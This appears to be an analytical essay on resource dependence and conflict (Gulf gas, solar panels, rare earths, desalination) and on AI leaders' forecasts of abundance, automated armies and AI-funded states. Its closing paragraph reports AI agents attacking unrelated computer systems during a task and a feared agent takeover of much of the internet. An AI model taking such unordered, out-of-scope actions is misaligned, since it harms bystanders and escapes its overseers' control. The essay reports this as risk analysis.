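Americans who use natural gas are better protected from foreign shortages than drivers are. Exporters must cool the gas in special terminals before shipping it, and those terminals already run close to full capacity. A shortage in Asia therefore can't draw much more gas out of the United States, which keeps the American price well below the Asian one. So self-sufficiency protects buyers better when the resource is hard to export.

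### Losing fuel and losing panels

Solar power could reduce a country's dependence on the strait, but most countries buy their panels from China. A country that can't import more panels stops adding to its solar power but keeps what it has, because panels work for 25 years or more. A gas power station, by contrast, shuts down soon after its fuel supply stops.

The equipment does wear out eventually. Panels lose about 0.5 percent of their output each year, while the inverters that convert their current for household use last perhaps 12 years. If a country's inverters are of all ages and it has no spares, about a twelfth of them fail each year. This table shows how much of its electricity a country would still get from each source after losing its imports:

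| Imports lost | After one month | After one year | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas, with ten days in storage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Panels | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Panels and inverters | 99% | 91% | 57% |

Even in the worst solar case, the country would have several years to find another supplier or learn to make inverters itself. Internet-connected inverters carry a more immediate risk, because a manufacturer or hacker might be able to switch off many at once.

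Pakistan shows how quickly a poor country can switch to solar power. It imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, many of them to replace expensive and unreliable grid power in homes, farms and factories. If these panels average a sixth of their maximum output, they would generate about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from gas would take roughly 50 shiploads of liquefied gas.

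Pakistan had been buying more than 100 shiploads of liquefied natural gas a year, nearly all from Qatar. In 2025 it was asking Qatar to defer cargoes it no longer needed, so it entered the war less dependent on the Strait of Hormuz than it would have been without solar panels.

The protection was also cheap. At about 10 cents a watt, the panels cost roughly $1.7 billion before installation. Fifty shiploads of gas at $10 per million British thermal units cost $1.6 billion, and the buyer has to buy more gas the next year.

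But solar panels mostly protect the people who own them. A family without a roof of its own still buys power from the grid, and its bills can rise as richer customers leave, because fewer people share the fixed costs. Panels also produce nothing after dark, when Pakistan still needs gas, hydropower or batteries.

Solar power does much less to replace oil. Japan has one of the world's largest solar fleets, yet its crude imports fell by 1.9 million barrels a day, most of what it normally buys, between February and April 2026. Its panels could not fuel trucks, ships or aircraft. Solar power also does little to ease Pakistan's shortages of diesel and cooking gas, which are among the fuels the war made scarcest. Electric vehicles and stoves would let solar power replace more of these fuels, but they take years to spread.

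### China's hold on panels and rare earths

China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and about 95 percent of the silicon wafers inside them. It also refines around 90 percent of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Most electric cars and many wind turbines need these magnets, but ordinary solar panels contain no rare earths.

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries had to halt some production. That October, China announced much broader controls, covering more rare earths and some battery materials, but suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met. In January 2026, during a quarrel with Japan over Taiwan, it banned exports to the Japanese military of goods with both civilian and military uses.

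These controls show that China is willing to use its position as a supplier for political ends, but not that it could turn off another country's solar power. Magnets are more like fuel for a car factory, which needs new ones every day, but cars already on the road keep running without new supplies. The same import can therefore give a supplier a lot of power over manufacturers and very little over people who already own the product.

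China can also raise the price of panels without banning exports. It ended a 9 percent tax rebate on exported panels in April 2026, mainly to discourage its manufacturers from selling below cost. After that, an importer planning to replace Gulf gas with solar power would have had to pay more for new panels or install them more slowly, but the price of power from its existing panels did not change.

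Japan has reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths before. After China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan provided about $250 million in loans and investment to an Australian mining company, among other measures. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to 60 percent over the next decade. That was a good return on a small investment, but Japan still bought most of its supply from China.

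### What protection costs

Optimists can reply that dependence is an engineering problem. If a city needs the output of ten equal plants and has twelve, an enemy must disable three to cause a shortage, whereas a single hit may be enough if the city relies on one large plant.

The Gulf states already have some of this protection. Their 3,401 plants can make 22.67 million cubic metres a day, but in 2022 they averaged about 16 million, so more than a quarter of their capacity may be spare. The Yeshiva World's *Iranian Strike Damages A Kuwait Desalination Plant* (2026) reports that 56 plants make over 90 percent of the Gulf's desalinated water. The capacity figures are a better guide to the states' position, because the 56-plant figure comes from a CIA analysis that seems to be more than forty years old.

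More spare capacity would be expensive but affordable. The plant Kuwait ordered in August costs about $1,360 per cubic metre of daily capacity. At that rate, expanding all six countries' capacity by a fifth would cost $6.2 billion, slightly less than Jordan's Aqaba project. Spread over 30 years at 5 percent interest, that is about $400 million a year, or $6.50 for each of the 62 million residents, excluding staff and maintenance costs.

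Smaller plants cost more per unit of capacity, which is one reason cheap supply tends to come from a few large sites. Dubai's Hassyan plant is three times the size of Kuwait's new one and costs about $1,120 per cubic metre of daily capacity, 18 percent less than Kuwait's. The contracts may not cover exactly the same work, but engineers generally expect savings from size. A utility that always accepts the lowest bid will therefore tend to build large plants, which are tempting targets.

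Extra plants also help only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Twelve plants may all stop if they share a power grid or a coast covered in oil. Solar panels and batteries could keep a small plant running through a blackout, but they wouldn't remove oil from its seawater. Stored water protects against both problems, and Kuwait has signed a $244 million contract to expand one complex's storage and pumping, according to Zawya's *Kuwait signs $244mln contract to expand Shuwaikh water distribution complex*.

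The Gulf states are likely to spend $20 billion to $30 billion on new oil pipelines that avoid the strait. At its peak, the war's effect on shipping raised the cost of sending a barrel to Asia by about $30, to $37. At that rate, the extra freight on oil still passing through the strait would be about $260 million a day, so the pipelines would cost as much as two and a half to four months of extra freight. But pipelines are also fixed targets, and lower flows through an existing Saudi pipeline helped reduce the Gulf's exports in November.

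The greater difficulty is the time these projects take. The new pipelines will take four or five years, and the Emirates' plan to store two days of water, announced in 2017, has a target date of 2036. Until such projects are finished, an adversary has the same incentive to act early as the declining country in the commitment problem, because its threats will be less effective later. Hamidreza Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, warned in December that Iran may prefer to risk escalation now, before its position gets any weaker.

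## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI-driven abundance

Hassabis is one of several people running AI companies who predict abundance. He hopes that nearly free energy will end resource conflicts. The others predict much more than cheap energy but say less about these conflicts, and one doubts that abundance will bring peace.

### What the leaders of AI companies predict

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Robots would mine minerals, drive trucks and build more robots, and the cost of intelligence would fall to near the cost of electricity as data centre construction became automated. Altman also promised "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, who made the same prediction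 about electricity in 1954 and also proposed nuclear desalination plants for the Middle East.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV*, published that September, says that growth in one area does not require decline in another. This resembles Hassabis's non-zero-sum world, but with robots rather than fusion as the source of abundance. Musk also told the forum that electricity and raw materials would still be limited, so his forecast leaves room for conflict over them.

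In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to cure most diseases and greatly reduce poverty, but saw "no strong reason" to think it would favour peace, because both sides of a conflict can use it. He pointed out that people at the start of the twentieth century had wrongly thought war was behind them.

Amodei has since become more worried. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) warns of drone armies and mass unemployment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) still predicts "a world of abundance" but calls on companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what AI's builders and the societies that govern it choose to do.

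Critics have gone further. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described Altman's thesis as "AI is all upside". That is a little unfair, because Altman mentions job losses and the need to keep AI under control. He also makes good governance a condition of abundance, but he says little in the essay about how to get it.

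### Replacing a resource or extracting it

A technology that replaces a contested resource makes that resource less valuable, but one that makes it cheaper to extract can make it more valuable. Most forecasts of AI-driven abundance include both kinds of technology.

| Forecast | Effect on contested resources | Who gains first | What stays scarce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-free energy | Replaces river water near the coast, but makes groundwater cheaper to pump | Coastal cities and owners of power plants | Inland water and grid connections |
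| Automated labour | Makes almost everything cheaper to extract, and substitutes cheaper to build | Owners of robots, chips and land | Land, rich ores and well-paid work |
| Asteroid mining | Could replace some mines on Earth | The few countries and companies with the rockets | Asteroids that are easy to reach |
| A second Green Revolution | Lowers the value of farmland if yields rise everywhere | Farmers who can use the new seeds | Water and particular pieces of land |

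Automated labour is the hardest to judge because it affects both the contested resource and its substitutes. In the earlier mining example, a cheaper way to dig made a mine more worth seizing if only that mine used it, and less worth seizing if every mine did. Robots would have the same effects, but either way the miners they replaced would have less to lose by fighting.

Asteroid mining would be a true substitute, like synthetic nitrate, but it is a long way off. NASA spent about $1 billion on a mission that brought back 120 grams of an asteroid in 2023, or more than $8 million a gram. Platinum sells for less than $100 a gram. Regular mining would cost far less per gram than that mission did. But if platinum from space ever became cheap, South Africa's platinum industry, which employs more than 150,000 people, would face a price collapse like the one that hit Colombia's coffee growers.

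There could also be a rush for the best asteroids. In 2015 Congress gave Americans the right to own what they mine in space. The Guano Islands Act had similarly let them claim islands, though the 2015 law makes no claim to territory. Congress passed the guano law because buyers had no good substitute for guano. Rivals in space could keep mining on Earth instead, so they are unlikely to go to war over an asteroid.

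Amodei hopes for an "AI-driven second Green Revolution" to help poor countries catch up. The first one mainly helped farmers who had water and fertilizer, and it made the rivers of Punjab more valuable. Seeds that resist drought and need little fertilizer would be more like the sweet potato, which reduced revolts in China because poor families could grow it in bad years. So which crops AI improves matters more for peace than how much it raises the average harvest.

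### When machines do the work

Automation could increase fighting even if it makes a country richer. In the contest model, two villages that fight over a mine worth $80,000 a year field 10 fighters each when the wage is $2,000. If AI halves the wage and the mine keeps its value, each village fields 20 fighters, and their combined spending on fighters stays at $40,000.

Wages have usually risen with automation. Amodei explains that when machines did 90 percent of a job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. When machines took over nearly all of farming, workers moved to factories and then to offices. He doubts this pattern will repeat because AI is improving faster than earlier technologies and can do many kinds of mental work at once, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. Developers can also find and fix its weaknesses within months. He agreed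 in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, so a halving of wages is hypothetical.

Public payments could prevent the extra fighting, but only some kinds would work:

| Situation | What a fighter gives up | Fighters per village |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage of $2,000 | $2,000 | 10 |
| Wage falls to $1,000 | $1,000 | 20 |
| Wage falls, and everyone gets $1,000 | $1,000 | 20 |
| Wage falls, and workers get a $1,000 subsidy | $2,000 | 10 |

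A basic income paid to everyone makes up for lost wages but does not change the choice between working and fighting, because fighters get it too. A wage subsidy makes working more attractive because only workers get it, and Dal Bó and Dal Bó propose taxing capital and subsidizing wages.

In one respect, the model understates how much basic income discourages fighting, because it ignores that a fighter who dies stops receiving the income. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 a year for life is worth up to $20,000. If a year of fighting carries a 5 percent risk of death, joining therefore means an expected loss of up to $1,000. People who are less desperate may also be less willing to risk their lives for money.

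In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Those taxes would also give people more reason to fight for control of the government, because whoever seized power could cancel the payments and keep the money. Nigeria's payments to former militants reduced attacks on its oil industry until the government cut the payments. A basic income would protect better against conflict if no single government or faction could stop it.

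### When machines do the fighting

Wages restrain conflict only as long as armies need people. Suppose both villages can buy drones that each do the work of one fighter for $200 a year. Each village then buys 100 drones, and together they still spend $40,000. Nobody has to give up a job to fight, so neither high wages nor wage subsidies reduce the fighting. The amount of fighting now depends only on the value of the mine and the price of drones.

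The result is very different if only one village has drones and its opponent has to hire fighters at $1,000 each. The first village buys about 56 drones, its opponent hires about 11 fighters, and the first village has an 83 percent chance of winning. If drones cost $20, it buys about 77, its opponent hires one or two fighters, and the chance rises to 98 percent. Combined spending falls from $40,000 to about $3,000.

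If only one side had an automated army, it could therefore nearly end the fighting by making resistance hopeless. A researcher who counted battles would see peace, even though the defeated village had lost its mine. Amodei worries about this outcome within countries as well as between them. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. With automated weapons, a handful of leaders might not need anyone else's cooperation.

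### Governments that live on AI income

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future economy run by AI to an oil state. Governments usually need their people to work and pay taxes, so they have reason to build schools, roads and courts. A government funded by oil doesn't need most people's work or taxes. If AI replaces workers, Drago and Laine argue, governments will get their revenue from a few AI companies and lose their financial reason to invest in everybody else. AI could be worse than oil because it will not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state needs.

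Drago and Laine use Oman and Equatorial Guinea to illustrate the range of outcomes. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut infant mortality only from 263 to 109. According to research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine cite, autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and drones to remove that threat. In the contest model, the people would correspond to the village without drones, and the rulers would have little reason to buy them off.

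Democracies might do better. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain Norway's better outcome. The commenter also found its scenario implausible, because it seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop improving before it becomes dangerous.

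The evidence about oil is also less settled than the comparison suggests. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarizes two decades of research linking oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth, but notes that many studies disagree and that results differ between regions. The evidence on war is narrower and mainly concerns fighting near oilfields and a few revolutionary governments.

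AI could still become large enough for the comparison with oil to matter. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related firms earning about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of current US national income. Colgan calls a country a petrostate when its oil exports reach the same share of its income. However, these companies would have huge costs, so their rent would be smaller than their revenue. An AI company's income is also harder to seize than an oilfield's, because it depends on skilled staff, imported chips and customers who can leave. A rebel group that captured a data centre could not keep it running for long, but the faction that controlled the government could still tax the company's income.

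### Disputes over power, water and sites

AI is making some resources scarcer before it makes any of them abundant. The IEA projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 and that their carbon emissions would rise by 70 percent by then (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That much electricity is about twice what data centres use now and roughly 3 percent of the world's total.

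Greater efficiency has not stopped AI's electricity use from rising. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the electricity used per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, because more people use AI and newer uses such as agents need more power. If the energy per task fell by 90 percent and total use doubled, people would be running 20 times as many tasks. Cheap pumps similarly increased total groundwater use in Punjab.

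Altman's forecast suggests this could continue. If electricity becomes the main cost of intelligence, cheaper electricity will make intelligence cheaper, and people will buy more of it. Whether total electricity use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

AI's pressure on electricity supply is mostly local. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites would have a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, or about 540 megawatts each. A site that size uses as much electricity as roughly 450,000 American homes. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build all of these, but each application competes for a place in the grid connection queue.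 A fusion plant would not shorten that queue unless the power lines were built too.

Residents and local governments have already fought over these projects:

- **The Dalles, Oregon.** The city sued a newspaper in 2021 to keep Google's water use secret. It gave up the next year, and the records showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water.
- **Santiago, Chile.** Residents opposed a Google data centre that would have used groundwater for cooling during a long drought. In 2024 a court partly revoked its permit, and Google said it would redesign the project to use air cooling.
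- **Dublin, Ireland.** Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, and a local council refused Google permission to build another.
- **Memphis, Tennessee.** Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough electricity quickly. In 2025 a civil rights organization threatened to sue over the pollution.

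In both Santiago and Memphis, the company found a substitute that replaced one problem with another. Air cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity, and turbines avoid the wait for a grid connection but pollute the air nearby.

Amodei says that data centres' water use is not a problem, and on a national scale he is largely right. Altman gives a figure of 0.000085 gallons per ChatGPT query, so a billion queries would use 85,000 gallons. But Google's data centres in The Dalles used about 355 million gallons in 2021. At Dubai's price for desalinated water, that amount would cost about $490,000, which Google could easily afford. The obstacles were instead that The Dalles is far from the sea and that residents did not know how much water Google was using.

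Electricity bills have caused a wider dispute. On the largest US grid, which serves about 67 million people, the price of reserving power station capacity rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to data centres, or about $140 per resident. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies should pay for such increases, which Anthropic has pledged to do. They can afford it, since $9.3 billion is about 2 percent of what five large technology companies invested in 2025. He also thinks hostility to data centres comes largely from broader worries about AI and the economy. If he is right, cheaper electricity would ease the dispute over bills, but much of the hostility would remain.

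### Chips and sudden shifts in power

Chips are the AI input most likely to cause trouble between major powers. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The next year, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. China suspended the ban in November 2025, and a month later President Trump agreed to allow sales of a fairly advanced Nvidia chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Both governments have therefore used trade restrictions for security and as bargaining tools.

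In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies block rivals' access to chips and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Some countries may refuse AI's benefits if they must give political loyalty in return, just as Jordan gave up a water deal with Israel over the war in Gaza.

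The plan also shows how abundance can fail to reach a rival. AI might make energy and medicine cheap for members of the coalition, but the coalition would keep the chips scarce for everyone else. Amodei gives a military reason for this in his June essay, writing that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

If he is right, the commitment problem could be severe. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 a year for the next ten years, and a war would cost each of them 20. One country has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but its rival's AI will cut that to 5 percent next year.

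- If it attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480.
- If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year, and next year it can demand only what war would then bring, which is 0.05 × 900 − 20 = 25. The total is 125.

The weaker country attacks, and would still attack unless war cost it more than 400. Nuclear weapons probably keep the cost far above that. But in his January essay, Amodei doubts that they will keep deterring attacks, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A country that feared losing its deterrent would have a reason to act before that happened.

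Critics think Amodei neglects this danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that he ignores the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like preparations for attack. But Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI models would bring military dominance, because factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If that is true, power will shift slowly and the commitment problem will be milder. The two governments may also disagree about how much military power a lead in AI would bring, which would make a deal harder.

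Slowing AI down could help. In the example, suppose the weaker country's chance of winning falls over the next year from 50 percent to 45 percent instead of to 5 percent. If it waits, it can get 100 this year and then demand at least 0.45 × 900 − 20 = 385, for a total of 485, slightly more than the 480 it expects from attacking. Amodei proposed his slowdown mainly so that safety research could keep up, and he wants the United States to keep its lead. But if the balance of power changed more slowly, rivals would also have more time to settle their disputes.

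### The case for optimism

AI could make many things cheaper at once, whereas desalination made only water cheaper. With free energy alone, water from Dubai's Hassyan plant would still cost 25.5 cents per cubic metre. If robots also halved the cost of building and running the plant, the price would be about 13 cents, which some farmers could afford. In Amman, the same changes might bring the price down to about 90 cents. But rapid growth could also raise interest rates. If they rose from 5 to 10 percent, the Hassyan water would cost about 19 cents rather than 13.

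Cheap goods would soften the effect of lower wages. If wages and prices both halve, workers can buy as much as before, and if a mine's value halves too, fighting over it does not increase. But land that kept its price would still attract twice as many fighters.

Abundance could also make compensation affordable. Altman expects the world to get rich so quickly that people will seriously consider policies they could not before. Amodei thinks annual growth of 10 to 20 percent may be possible. If a country growing at 10 percent gave 1 percent of its national income to people harmed by a new technology, its income would grow by that amount in about five weeks. But the Mountain Aquifer was already cheap to share, and Israel and the Palestinians still have not agreed on how to divide it.

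AI might do more by making agreements easier to check. Software can estimate each field's water use from satellite images, without a meter on every well. Governments could use it to cheaply enforce a limit on a shared aquifer, if they were willing to penalize farmers who exceeded it.

AI could also help with the secrecy that makes war more likely. Two rivals like Russia and Japan in 1904 could in principle give their war plans to an AI system that reported only each side's chance of winning. But each would have to trust that the system was accurate and that the other had not tampered with it. Amodei acknowledges a similar difficulty with his proposal to make AI companies' promises verifiable by having outside evaluators work inside them, as bank supervisors do in banks. He expects it to be much harder to check whether authoritarian governments comply. Even perfect verification would not solve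 every commitment problem, because a rival could still break its promises once it was stronger.

Some things also stay scarce no matter how rich people become. If incomes rise tenfold and people spend the same share on homes by the sea, those homes will cost about ten times as much, because there will be no more of them. Rank is scarce too, since two countries can both double their incomes but only one can be the stronger. Amodei's plan for the coalition is largely about which one it will be.

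### How AI differs from nitrates and wheat

The historical cases are most useful for judging the parts of these forecasts that concern single resources. Even if AI invents better pumps and drills, water will still be expensive to pump uphill, and a mine with lower costs than its competitors will still be a tempting target.

The price studies are much less informative about a technology that replaces labour in general. When Brazil and Vietnam made coffee cheap, Colombian growers lost income, but Colombia still had other jobs. If Amodei is right about the breadth of AI, displaced workers may find no other work, and the effect on conflict could be larger than any study of crop prices has measured. The effect could also be smaller if those workers receive generous payments or if armies stop needing them. None of the price studies covers a country where most people live on transfers and machines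 do most of the fighting.

Forecasts of AI-driven abundance also differ from these cases in speed. Desalinated water took more than 50 years to reach the price that Weinberg forecast, and the potato took more than a century to spread across Europe. Governments had time to adjust, though they often wasted it. The Champaran planters put the most pressure on their tenants while indigo was losing its value, so a faster change might shorten such a period. But it would also give courts and legislatures less time to intervene and could put many industries through the same crisis at once.

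AI systems can also take harmful actions that nobody ordered. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Fertilizer and desalination plants never posed this risk, so their history is no guide to how often it would lead to conflict or how governments would respond.
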